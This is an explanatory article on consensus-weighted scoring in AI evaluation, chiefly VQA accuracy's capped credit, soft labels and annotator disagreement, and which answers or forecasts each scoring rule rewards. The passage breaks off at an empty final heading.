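# Consensus-weighted scoring and what it teaches models about hedging between human answers

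## What is consensus-weighted scoring?

Consensus-weighted scoring is any scoring method in which the credit for an answer depends on how many people gave it. AI researchers use it when they have no answer key, or doubt that one could exist. They put the same question to several people, count the replies and score a model by how well it agrees with them. Psychologists have scored some tests of people in the same way. The choice of scoring rule hardly matters when nearly everyone agrees, but when people split, it determines whether a model scores higher by siding with the majority or by hedging. This matters because developers use such scores to train and select models.

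Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image. To build the dataset described in *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers write questions that would stump a "smart robot", then had ten other workers answer each one. For the question "Would you like to fly in that?", four workers said yes and six said no. Kafle and Kanan (2016) cite it in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the field, as an example of a subjective question with no single objectively correct answer. The workers had been instructed to reply matter-of-factly and keep their opinions out, which was impossible here because the question could only be answered with an opinion.

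### From votes to labels

An annotator is a person who supplies an answer or label that researchers use to train or score a model. The vote share of an answer is the fraction of annotators who gave it. In the flying question, "no" has a vote share of 0.6 and "yes" has 0.4. A hard label is the single answer that researchers keep for an item, usually the majority's, which here is "no". A soft label keeps the vote shares of all the answers.

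The conversion works the same way with more than two options. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. In one item, someone says "hi", the reply is "hi", and four annotators rate the sarcasm of the reply from 1 to 6. They chose 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label puts half the probability on 1, a quarter each on 2 and 3, and none on the rest. The hard label would be 1, the same as if all four had chosen 1.

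Whether that loss matters depends on the question. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts the majority answer for questions on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but rejects it for many questions about language, such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training on hard labels forces models into false confidence on ambiguous items. This can happen because a model trained on the hard label "no" receives the same target whether annotators split six to four or ten to none.

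### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can split six to four because some made mistakes, because the item was ambiguous, or because their tastes or values differ. With the flying question, some may have misread it or clicked the wrong button, or the image may have left it unclear what "that" referred to. Or all ten may have understood the question, and some like flying more than others do. Taste is the obvious explanation here, but a reader infers it from the wording of the question, not from the numbers. The same split among ten people counting sheep in a photograph would mean that at least four of them had miscounted.

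For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They divide the causes more finely, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator, and argue that problems that look alike in the results often need different remedies. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) explain that better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface can reduce errors. These remedies won't make people with different values agree, and Xu and colleagues think that nobody should try to make them agree.

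*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes close to directly testing how much a vote count reveals about which kind of disagreement is present. Four annotators read 500 sentence pairs, decided whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or left it open, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

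In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators had said that the first sentence neither entailed nor contradicted the second, one had chosen entailment, and one had chosen contradiction. Entailment and contradiction therefore had the same vote share, but in the second round all four annotators rejected the explanation for entailment, while two accepted the explanation for contradiction even though its own author had withdrawn it.

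Weber-Genzel and colleagues also had votes from 100 crowd workers on each of these pairs. They ranked the four annotators' labels by how few of the 100 had chosen them. Of the hundred least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 expected from picking at random. An unpopular answer is therefore more likely to be a mistake, but annotators still stood by roughly two thirds of these labels. The researchers found 47 errors when they instead ranked labels by the other annotators' verdicts on the explanations. The study is small and its definition of error is strict (people can stand by a mistake or abandon a good answer), but it suggests that reasons contain information that even a hundred votes do not.

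*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, highlighting the words that justified their choice. Many pairs who chose different labels had highlighted exactly the same words, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from misreading and more likely reflects different thresholds for what counts as hateful. With three annotators per post and no information about who they were, the study could not establish whether cultural background or personal quirk explained the difference.

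An annotator's vote isn't fixed either. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, cites an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the flying question resembles those tasks, the same ten people might split five to five on another day.

In practice, the causes also overlap. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, took 44,955 visual questions on which the ten answers were not identical and asked five workers per question to choose the reasons from a list of nine. Counting a reason when at least two workers chose it, they found ambiguity in 81.3% of the questions, answers at different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") in 72.9%, and synonyms in 68.3%. Spam accounted for about 1.1%. More than half the questions had three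 reasons. The workers were guessing after the fact why other people's answers differed, and the list had no separate category for honest mistakes, so we can't tell from these figures how common error is. They do show that much of the apparent disagreement in VQA is about wording rather than error or taste.

Agreement can also mislead. When asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?", five of ten VQA annotators answered "yes". This was the most common answer, but Kafle and Kanan point out that it is completely wrong for the question. According to Harvey and colleagues, agreement is some evidence that a label is reliable, meaning that another round of annotation would give the same result, but it does not prove that the label is valid.

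### Two families of score

Scores in the older family grade a single answer from the model by how many annotators gave it. Mode scoring gives full credit for the most common human answer and none for any other, so on the flying question "no" earns 1 and "yes" earns 0. Proportion scoring gives credit equal to the vote share, so "no" earns 0.6 and "yes" earns 0.4. Capped credit rises with the number of agreeing annotators, up to a ceiling. The VQA dataset's own measure reaches that ceiling at three annotators, so both answers earn full marks.

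Depending on the rule, the same ten votes put "no" ahead of "yes" by a whole point, by a fifth of a point, or not at all. The rules also differ in how much each annotator's vote can change the scores. If two of the six people who said no had said yes instead, mode scoring would have raised "yes" from 0 to 1 and lowered "no" from 1 to 0, while proportion scoring would have raised "yes" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowered "no" from 0.6 to 0.4.

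None of these rules accounts for how sure the model was. A model that puts 51% of its probability on "no" gets the same score as one that puts 99% there, because both answer "no".

Scores in the other family use a distributional target. The model forecasts the share of votes for each answer instead of picking one, and its forecast is compared with the soft label. One such score is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, where smaller is better. On the flying question, a forecast of 60% "no" and 40% "yes" matches the vote and has a distance of 0. An even forecast has a distance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A forecast of 100% "no" has a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although "no" wins under mode scoring.

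For ratings on a scale, Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A forecast of 4 is therefore nearly right when the annotators said 5, whereas under the Manhattan distance it would score no better than a forecast of 1. Forecasts can also be scored with proper scoring rules, under which a model does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimates.

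### Three senses of hedging

People use the word "hedging" for quite different behaviours, and much confusion about whether a score rewards it comes from running them together.

A model can hedge by spreading its probability over several answers, as in the forecast of 60% and 40%. It can also choose a safe or middle answer that few people would call badly wrong, or avoid committing by replying "it depends" or "some people would". Only the first kind of hedge estimates how many people are on each side.

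An item from the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe shows how giving the middle answer differs from forecasting the spread of answers. On a scale from −5 to 5, four annotators rated how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" paraphrase each other. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. Two people thought the questions were different, two thought they were nearly the same, and nobody chose the middle. Under proportion scoring, an answer of 0 earns nothing, while each of the four annotators' ratings earns a quarter.

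The Wasserstein distance penalises 0 less. A forecast that puts all its probability on 0 is (3 + 1 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3.25 points away from the human distribution. Putting everything on 4 also gives 3.25, and putting everything on 5 gives 3.75. So the middle answer, which no annotator gave, scores as well as the best single answer that any of them did give. But a forecast that reflects the two camps, with half its probability on −2 and half on 4, is only 0.75 points away.

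Worded hedges score worst when scoring depends on matching strings. The VQA measure of Agrawal and colleagues counts the annotators who gave exactly the same answer as the model, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. A model that replies "it depends" to the flying question scores zero, because all ten annotators said yes or no. A separate question asked the annotators whether they thought they had answered correctly, with "maybe" among the options, but the formula doesn't use those replies. Weber-Genzel and colleagues likewise let their annotators answer "I don't know", collected 331 such responses, and set them aside before the second round. A scoring key made this way contains hardly any human hedges for a model to match, however unsure the annotators were.

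A single score can therefore encourage one kind of hedging and penalise another. The Manhattan distance gives a better score to the spread forecast on the flying question, but it has no way to credit the answer "it depends".

### The DAQUAR measures

Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) proposed two early consensus measures for visual question answering in *Ask Your Neurons*. They used DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes, and collected more answers to reach about five per question. They wanted to favor the answer most people prefer, while acknowledging that some questions can be read in more than one way.

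Both measures begin by comparing the model's answer with each person's answer, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for every person. In the strictest version the similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A softer version gives some credit for related words, such as "carton" for "box". With K people and similarities s₁ to s_K, the scores for one question are:

- average consensus = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K
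- min consensus = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s_K

The name "min" refers to the minimal form of consensus, agreement with one person, even though the formula takes a maximum.

Average consensus favours what Malinowski and colleagues call "mainstream" answers. With exact matching it is the same as proportion scoring, and gives "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.4 on the flying question. Min consensus gives both answers 1. Malinowski and colleagues proposed using the two metrics together because each captures something the other misses. A low average may mean that the model was wrong, or only that it took a less common reading of the question, and min consensus shows whether at least one person shared that reading. On its own, though, min consensus would be far too generous, because a wrong answer gets full marks if even one careless annotator gave it.

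Malinowski and colleagues also scored people by these rules, marking the original DAQUAR answers against the newly collected ones. With exact matching, humans scored 36.8% on average consensus and 60.5% on min consensus, compared with 13.5% and 26.5% for their best model. Surprisingly, even under min consensus, the more lenient rule, about two in five of the original answers matched none of the new ones. With only about five people per question, a sensible answer could easily score zero.

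With exact matching, min consensus is capped credit with the cap at one vote, so an answer gets full credit if at least one annotator gave it. Under average consensus, credit rises with each matching vote and is full only when all annotators agree. In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues set the cap at three votes out of ten.

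## What does VQA accuracy reward, and how do models trained for it answer?

VQA accuracy, the measure with the cap at three votes, gives an answer this much credit:

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

Here n is the number of annotators, out of ten, whose answer exactly matches the model's. One match earns a third of a point, two earn two thirds, and three or more earn the full point. A model's benchmark score is its average over all the questions.

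The evaluation script standardizes answers before comparing them. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it makes all letters lowercase, turns number words into digits, removes articles, restores missing apostrophes in contractions, drops full stops unless they mark a decimal, and replaces most other punctuation with a space. "The two dogs." therefore matches "2 dogs", but "dog" still doesn't match "dogs". Agrawal and colleagues decided against softer measures of word similarity because these often group words that should be distinguished, such as "left" and "right". Exact matching was workable because 89.32% of the answers about photographs were single words. However, it treats annotators who use synonyms, such as "happy" and "joyful", as disagreeing.

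### Full credit takes four votes

Although the formula doesn't show it, the official script leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the formula to the other nine and averages the results. This is meant to keep models' scores comparable with people's, since an annotator's answer can only be checked against the other nine.

Suppose n annotators gave the model's answer. In n of the ten rounds the script leaves out one of them, and n − 1 matches remain. In the other 10 − n rounds all n matches remain. The credit is therefore

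credit = [n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10

which gives

- one match: (1 × 0 + 9 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.3
- two matches: (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6
- three matches: (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9
- four matches: (4 × 1 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 1.0

In the official scores, an answer needs at least four matches to earn 1.0. Papers often print only the short formula, under which three are enough.

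On the flying question, "yes" has four votes and "no" has six, so both earn full credit. The table gives the credits for every way ten annotators can split between two answers.

| Votes (larger side – smaller side) | Credit for the more common answer | Credit for the less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 – 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 – 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 – 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 – 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 – 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
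| 5 – 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The majority answer never scores lower than the minority answer, but the gap shrinks as the vote gets closer and disappears at six to four. On the most evenly divided questions, a model gets the same score for either answer, but it must still give one of them because "it depends" scores zero.

Human annotators can be scored the same way, each against the other nine. On the flying question, an annotator who said yes matches three others, and one who said no matches five. All ten earn full credit, so human agreement on this question is 100% by this measure.

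### Too strict and too lenient

Human agreement over the whole dataset is lower. In their review, Kafle and Kanan put it at 83.3% and point out that no algorithm could score 100%. Agrawal and colleagues report that agreement was 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answer was neither yes or no nor a number.

A model can score above 83.3%, the average for individual annotators, because it can aim for the most popular answer every time, whereas the average includes annotators who gave unusual answers. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) cites a score of 84.03% for BEiT3, a vision-language model, on the second version of the dataset, but this higher score does not mean that BEiT3 sees better than people do.

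Kafle and Kanan found that the measure can be too lenient, but also too strict when people phrase their answers freely. On over 59% of "why" questions, fewer than three annotators gave the same answer, so no reply could earn full credit. Simple questions can have the same problem. Ten annotators asked where a dog was gave nine different answers, among them "floor", "inside" and "near food bowl". The highest-scoring reply, "on floor", matched two annotators and earns 0.6 under the official averaging.

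On yes/no questions the measure is too lenient. On more than 13% of them, both "yes" and "no" had more than three votes, so either answer earns full credit. A model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, although "yes" is the majority answer only 58% of the time. Even if "yes" earned full credit on all of that 58%, it would have to average about 0.31 (13 divided by 42) on the questions where most people said no to make up the other 13 points.

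Kafle and Kanan think that always answering "yes" should ideally score around 50%. Capped credit pushes the score above that whenever annotators disagree, even if "yes" and "no" are each the majority answer equally often. If every question split eight to two, with "yes" the majority answer on half of them and "no" on the other half, a model that always said "yes" would earn 1.0 on the first half and 0.6 on the second, and so score 80%. The excess over 50% has two sources, a dataset that leans towards "yes" and a rule that gives credit for minority answers, and correcting one does not correct the other.

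### What the second version repaired

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) fixed much of the imbalance in the dataset because they worried that models could score well without looking at the picture. For instance, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, since people tended to ask about things they could see.

Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new annotators then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost double the original number. The entropy of answers within each question type (a measure of how evenly they spread) rose by 56%. Always answering "yes" now earned 61.20% on yes/no questions, down from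 70.81% on the original test set. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, was trained on the old data and scored 60.36% overall when tested on the old data but 54.22% on the new, which suggests that it had been relying on the imbalance in the old answers.

The repair was incomplete. Workers could not find a suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and for about 9%, the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one.

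In VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers across images, so that the same question would get a "yes" for one picture and a "no" for another. They kept the ten annotators and the evaluation script. Balancing does not address disagreement over a single picture, so either answer still earns full credit when annotators split six to four.

### Training a model on the credits

Developers could use the scoring rule for training as well as testing. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that won the 2017 VQA challenge. The model chose from a fixed list of the 3,129 answers that appeared as correct more than eight times in the training data.

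Models of this kind compute a raw number for every candidate answer. Usually, a softmax turned these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, and the model was trained on one correct answer per question. Teney and colleagues instead gave each candidate its own sigmoid, which maps its number to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the other candidates. They set each candidate's training target to the credit it would earn under VQA accuracy.

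For a candidate with credit s and output ŝ, the training loss is

loss = −[s × log ŝ + (1 − s) × log(1 − ŝ)]

The slope of this loss with respect to ŝ is (ŝ − s) / [ŝ(1 − ŝ)], which is zero when ŝ equals s. The best output for each candidate is therefore its own credit. On the flying question, "no" and "yes" both have a credit of 1, so training pushes both outputs towards 1. Both can approach 1 because the two sigmoid outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total.

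The outputs estimate credit, not vote shares, and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the minority look larger than it was. A nine-to-one split has credits of 1.0 and 0.3, which rescale to 77% and 23%. An eight-to-two split becomes 62.5% and 37.5%, and a six-to-four split becomes 50% and 50%. For the flying question, a perfectly trained model's outputs would indicate that "yes" and "no" are both acceptable, but not that more people said no. The model answers with the candidate that has the highest output, so its choice here would be close to random.

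This follows from the target, not the sigmoid. *Learning Conditioned Graph Structures for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes a model that also has sigmoid outputs, but its target for each answer is that answer's votes divided by the number of valid answers. If all ten answers to the flying question count as valid, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, and the model's outputs estimate vote shares.

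Training on graded credits raised VQA accuracy. In the full model, replacing the sigmoids with a softmax lowered accuracy from 63.15% to 60.47%, but the softmax version also learned from only one answer per question. Teney and colleagues separated the two changes in a stripped-down model. It scored 55.38% with graded credits, 53.41% when only answers with full credit counted as correct, and 52.52% when a softmax with a single correct answer also replaced the sigmoids. In that model, more of the gain came from the graded credits than from the switch from a softmax to sigmoids.

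An earlier experiment suggests that graded credits help because annotators disagree. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports no significant difference between training objectives on a dataset with almost no ambiguous questions. Some of the benefit probably comes from synonyms rather than differences of opinion, since either can lead to several answers receiving credit.

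### Training on the most frequent answer

Later training practice went back to using a single answer. In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers usually fine-tune vision-language models (train them further on a particular task) to optimise for the most frequent answer, the hard label, and ignore the rest.

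The same ten votes, six for "no" and four for "yes", can thus produce three different sets of training targets. Credits give both answers a target of 1, vote shares give "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.4, and using only the most frequent answer gives "no" 1 and "yes" 0. VQA accuracy can't distinguish between models that have learned these different targets well on this question, because all of them can answer "no" and earn full marks.

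The winning VQA model of 2017 learned from every answer that had earned credit, so Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) overgeneralize when they describe earlier VQA models as simply trained on the most frequent label.

### How well do the probabilities match people?

Lan, Frassinelli and Plank compared the probabilities models assign across answers, not just to the top answer, with annotators' confidence in those answers. They tested BEiT3 on 3,248 validation questions from VQA v2, and LXMERT, an older and less accurate model, on 15,408. To measure human confidence, they took annotators' own reports of whether they had answered correctly, converted "yes" to 1, "maybe" to 0.5 and "no" to 0.01, and averaged these numbers over everyone who gave the same answer.

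This "human distribution" weights each answer by the average confidence of the annotators who gave it, not by its share of the votes. In the study's opening illustration, two of four annotators answered "blue and gray", one of them sure and the other unsure, while a third was sure of "blue". "Blue and gray" gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and "blue" gets 1. After rescaling, "blue" has a weight of 0.36 and "blue and gray" has 0.27, although twice as many annotators answered "blue and gray".

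The researchers then sorted the questions into three equal groups by how unsure the annotators were. They measured the mismatch with several statistics, including total variation distance, which is conventionally half the Manhattan distance. Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Annotators' uncertainty | BEiT3 accuracy | BEiT3 distance | LXMERT accuracy | LXMERT distance |
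|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.921 | 0.455 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Medium | 0.845 | 0.437 | 0.675 | 0.450 |
| High | 0.759 | 0.416 | 0.576 | 0.439 |
| All questions | 0.842 | 0.436 | 0.671 | 0.448 |

BEiT3 is 17 percentage points more accurate than LXMERT but hardly any closer to the distribution of human answers. Selecting models by VQA accuracy had evidently done little to improve this match. Both models were least accurate on the questions where annotators were most unsure, yet they came closest to the human distribution on those questions. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the models learning the majority's answer on easy questions and neglecting the others. In one example, "green", "yellow" and "blue" had similar weights based on the annotators' confidence, but both models put almost all their probability on "green".

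The way the human distribution was built offers another explanation. Suppose that eight people say "green", one says "yellow", one says "blue", and all ten are sure. Each answer then gets a weight of one third. A model that matched the vote shares exactly (80%, 10% and 10%) would be 0.47 away from this target, slightly worse than BEiT3's average on the low-uncertainty questions. The study therefore shows that the models fail to match annotators' confidence, but not how far they are from annotators' votes.

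The researchers obtained the models' probabilities by applying a softmax to the raw scores. For a model trained with separate sigmoids, as Teney and colleagues trained theirs, this would not produce vote shares even if the training had worked perfectly.

After training, Lan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less so. The constant that best matched BEiT3's confidence to its VQA accuracy was 0.6. It reduced the gap between them from 0.094 to 0.039, but the distance to the human distribution rose from 0.436 to 0.488. When they aimed for the human distribution instead, they used a constant of 2.0, which reduced the distance to 0.340.

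The two aims conflict partly because capped credit can give an answer full marks even when many annotators gave a different one. A model that puts 60% on "no" for the flying question matches the annotators' votes exactly. But "no" is certain to earn full credit, so by the standard of VQA accuracy the model is underconfident and should assign it 100%.

### Does annotator uncertainty help or harm training?

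In a 2026 study, Lan, Liu and colleagues made confidence part of the score. Their measure, HU-acc, multiplies an answer's VQA accuracy by the average confidence of the people who gave it. In one example about the colour of some uniforms, five annotators said "navy blue", three said "blue and white" and two said "black". Under the short formula, these answers score 1, 1 and 0.67. Under HU-acc, they score 0.99, 0.83 and 0.17. "Black" falls the most because the two people who said it were unsure, with an average confidence of 0.255.

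The researchers divided the training questions into three groups by annotator uncertainty and fine-tuned separate models on the same number of questions from each. Models trained on low-uncertainty questions had the highest HU-acc, and those trained on high-uncertainty questions had the lowest. Adding the high-uncertainty questions to the other two groups lowered the score. The pattern held for both VQA v2 and VizWiz, a dataset of questions asked by blind people.

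Under ordinary VQA accuracy, however, the differences were marginal. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that VQA accuracy fails to measure the harm. It could equally mean that the harm is small unless the metric is chosen to penalise answers that people were unsure about. The more cautious reading is that the uncertain questions add little.

The results also don't show that contested questions are bad for training, because people can disagree even when each is sure of their answer. Everyone who answered the flying question may have been quite certain of their own preference. If so, it belongs in the low-uncertainty group, among the questions that helped most.

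Lan and colleagues built a training method, HaDola, on these findings. It starts with human answers and confidence reports for a random 5% of the data, and fine-tunes a model on them to serve as a reference. It then works through the unlabelled questions in rounds:

1. It discards questions on which the current model's predictions fall outside a range typical of low- and medium-uncertainty questions.
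2. The model from the previous round answers the remaining questions, and its answers become their labels.
3. It removes labels that would push the model in a different direction from the human-labelled data, or that seem likely to worsen its results on validation questions.
4. It trains the model on what is left, with a loss that rewards correct answers, keeps the model near the reference and draws its probabilities towards the annotators' confidence.

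On VQA v2, HaDola reached an HU-acc of 76.75% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 77.63% with LLaVA 1.6-7B. With these two models and a third general-purpose model, InternVL2.5-8B, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all the human labels, but BEiT3 did better with ordinary fine-tuning. The selection of questions seems to matter, since choosing them at random lowered Qwen's score to 72.23%. Surprisingly, replacing the model's own labels with human ones also lowered it, to 73.91%, perhaps because HU-acc rewards confident answers.

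HaDola also brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' confidence on both datasets. But it labels each new question with a single answer, the model's own, so the label doesn't show whether people would have disagreed.

### When a model may decline

Agrawal and colleagues note that some annotators answered "maybe" to the original VQA questions, so a model can occasionally score by hedging in words, but nobody had told the annotators when to answer that way.

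VizWiz made declining to answer a regular response. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked aloud about photographs they took with their phones. Many of the photographs were blurred, badly lit or didn't show what the question was about. Ten crowd workers answered each question, with instructions to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. The workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.

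A model that replied "unanswerable" to everything could therefore score around 28% without looking at the photographs. This is an estimate from the make-up of the dataset. The true figure would be lower if many annotators used "unsuitable image" instead and the scorer treated it as a different answer. It would be higher if a few annotators also answered "unanswerable" to questions that most people could answer, since each of those votes receives partial credit. For comparison, always answering "yes" scores 25.98% on all of VQA v2.

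Capped credit also means that a model loses little by declining to answer questions about borderline photographs. If six workers read a label and four write "unanswerable", both replies earn full marks, even though the reading is more useful to a blind person who wants to know what the label says.

The score also has no extra penalty for a wrong answer. One VizWiz question asks what type of pills are in a picture, and the workers agreed that the image was unsuitable. A model that names the wrong medicine earns zero, the same as one that needlessly declines to identify a tin of soup. To maximize its score, a model should decline only when "unanswerable" is the most likely match, however dangerous a wrong guess might be.

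Researchers on selective prediction have tried to change this by letting a VQA model withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. They then have to judge the model by both how many questions it answers and how often those answers are right. Lan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Whitehead and colleagues that recommends abstaining over answering incorrectly. They compared HaDola with a selective method that Dancette and colleagues published in 2023. These two methods came closest to the annotators' confidence. In some cases the selective method came closer than HaDola, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the selective method discarding questions it classifies as too hard.

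Selective prediction does not necessarily teach a model to abstain when people disagree. If VQA accuracy still determines what counts as correct, the model risks nothing by giving either answer to the flying question, which split annotators six to four, because both earn full credit. It would have reason to answer that question and decline "Where is the dog?", for which annotators used nine different phrasings.

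### Where capped credit is still in use

VQA v2 and VizWiz remain in use, and in 2026 Lan and colleagues still describe VQA accuracy as the standard measure, though they argue for replacing it. It is also still used for questions that require knowledge from outside the image. *StaR-KVQA* (2025), which presents a method for answering such questions, scores open-ended replies with min(n/3, 1) and the same string cleanup as in 2015.

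Datasets with fewer annotators need a lower cap. *Analysis on Image Set Visual Question Answering* (2021) uses a version of the score for questions about sets of images, each with three annotators. An answer earns half a point if it matches one annotator and a full point if it matches two. When the annotators split two to one, the majority's answer earns full credit and the minority's earns half, so two different answers can never both earn full credit.

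## Which answer earns the most under each scoring rule?

A model's best response to a scoring rule is the answer or forecast with the highest expected score, given the information it has about how people will vote. A forecaster who knows more can still score worse. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician who knew the process behind the values predicted the true average each day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97, because the values were mostly low with occasional spikes that pulled the average well above the typical value. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who predicted the median instead had an average error of 0.86.

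The same analysis works for scores based on votes. Suppose researchers draw annotators at random from a large population in which 60% would answer no to the flying question and 40% would answer yes, and the model has accurate estimates of these shares.

### Single answers and the pull of the majority

Under proportion scoring, a model that says "no" with probability q and "yes" otherwise can expect to earn

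0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose 60% of people answer "no" and 40% answer "yes", and each answer scores the share of people who gave it. A model that says "no" with probability q then scores 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) on average. This rises with q, so the best response is to say "no" every time and score 0.60. A model that answered as people do, with "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time, would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The best-scoring model therefore never gives the minority answer, although four in ten people would. If people split 51% to 49%, always giving the majority answer still scores best, but only by about 0.01 over answering as people do.

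Mode scoring has the same best response but penalizes departures from it more. If the ten votes split six to four for "no", always answering "no" earns 1, while answering "no" 60% of the time, as people do, earns 0.6 on average.

Capped credit weakens the pull. With ten annotators and the short formula min(n/3, 1), an answer loses credit only if fewer than three people give it. The expected credit is

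1 − P(0 votes) − ⅔ × P(1 vote) − ⅓ × P(2 votes)

For "no", the probabilities of zero, one and two votes are about 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.011, so the expected credit is 0.995. For "yes", they are 0.006, 0.040 and 0.121, so the expected credit is 0.93. The official script, which requires four votes for full credit, gives 0.990 for "no" and 0.90 for "yes". "No" is still the best response, but it leads by 0.07 under the short formula and 0.09 under the official one, compared with 0.20 under proportion scoring. Giving each answer as often as people do loses less than 0.04 of expected credit under either formula.

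The lead grows with the cap. It would be 0.006 with a cap of one vote and 0.20 with a cap of ten, where capped credit is identical to proportion scoring.

### When the safe answer wins

So far we have assumed that the vote shares are known. When the model is uncertain what a picture shows, the rules can favour different answers. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a dog or a wolf. In either case, six of ten annotators will correctly say "dog" or "wolf", and the other four will say "animal".

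Under mode scoring, "dog" earns a full point half the time, and "animal" earns nothing because it is never the most common answer. Under proportion scoring, "dog" earns 0.6 half the time, an average of 0.3, while "animal" always earns 0.4. Under capped credit, "dog" averages 0.5 and "animal" always earns a full point.

Choosing "animal" is hedging in the sense of giving a safe answer. Mode scoring discourages it, proportion scoring favours it slightly, and capped credit favours it strongly, because capped credit rewards an answer that a fair number of people are sure to give over one that most people might give. The advantage depends on enough annotators using the broad word themselves, since a reply that matches nobody earns nothing. This is plausible in VQA, where Bhattacharya and colleagues often found annotators answering at different levels of detail.

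### Ratings on a scale

When people answer with numbers, a score can give partial credit for close answers. Gneiting sets out the two standard results. The model's best response is the median of people's answers if the penalty is the absolute distance between its answer and a person's, and the mean if the penalty is the squared distance.

The median scores highest under absolute distance. Moving the answer up by a small step brings it closer to every rating above it and takes it further from every rating below it, by the same amount each. The move therefore improves the score as long as more ratings are above the answer than below it, and stops helping when the two sides balance. Under squared distance, ratings far from the answer count for more, so a few extreme ratings can pull the best answer towards them.

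Suppose that half of all people rate a comment 1 on a five-point scale and half rate it 5. For an answer x, the expected squared distance is

½(x − 1)² + ½(5 − x)² = (x − 3)² + 4

When half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, the best response under squared distance is 3, even though nobody gave that rating. Its expected penalty is 4, compared with 8 for answering 1 or 5. Under absolute distance, every answer from 1 to 5 has an expected penalty of 2, so 3 is no better than 1 or 5. The pair of questions about aliens had the same kind of tie. Its ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. Any answer from −1 to 4 is a median and minimizes the total absolute distance, so 0 did as well as 4.

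The two penalties favour different answers when one group has a slight majority. If 60% of people say 1 and 40% say 5, absolute distance makes the majority's answer, 1, the best response because it is now the only median. Squared distance favours a middle answer, even though no one chose it. The mean is 2.6, and if the model must answer with a whole number, 3 is still the best choice, with an average penalty of 4 compared with 6.4 for 1.

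Either result is fine if the researchers want a mean or a median. Gneiting objects to asking for a "best" forecast without defining "best". He recommends that evaluators either disclose the scoring rule in advance or ask for a particular feature of the distribution and choose a score that suits it.

### When declining pays

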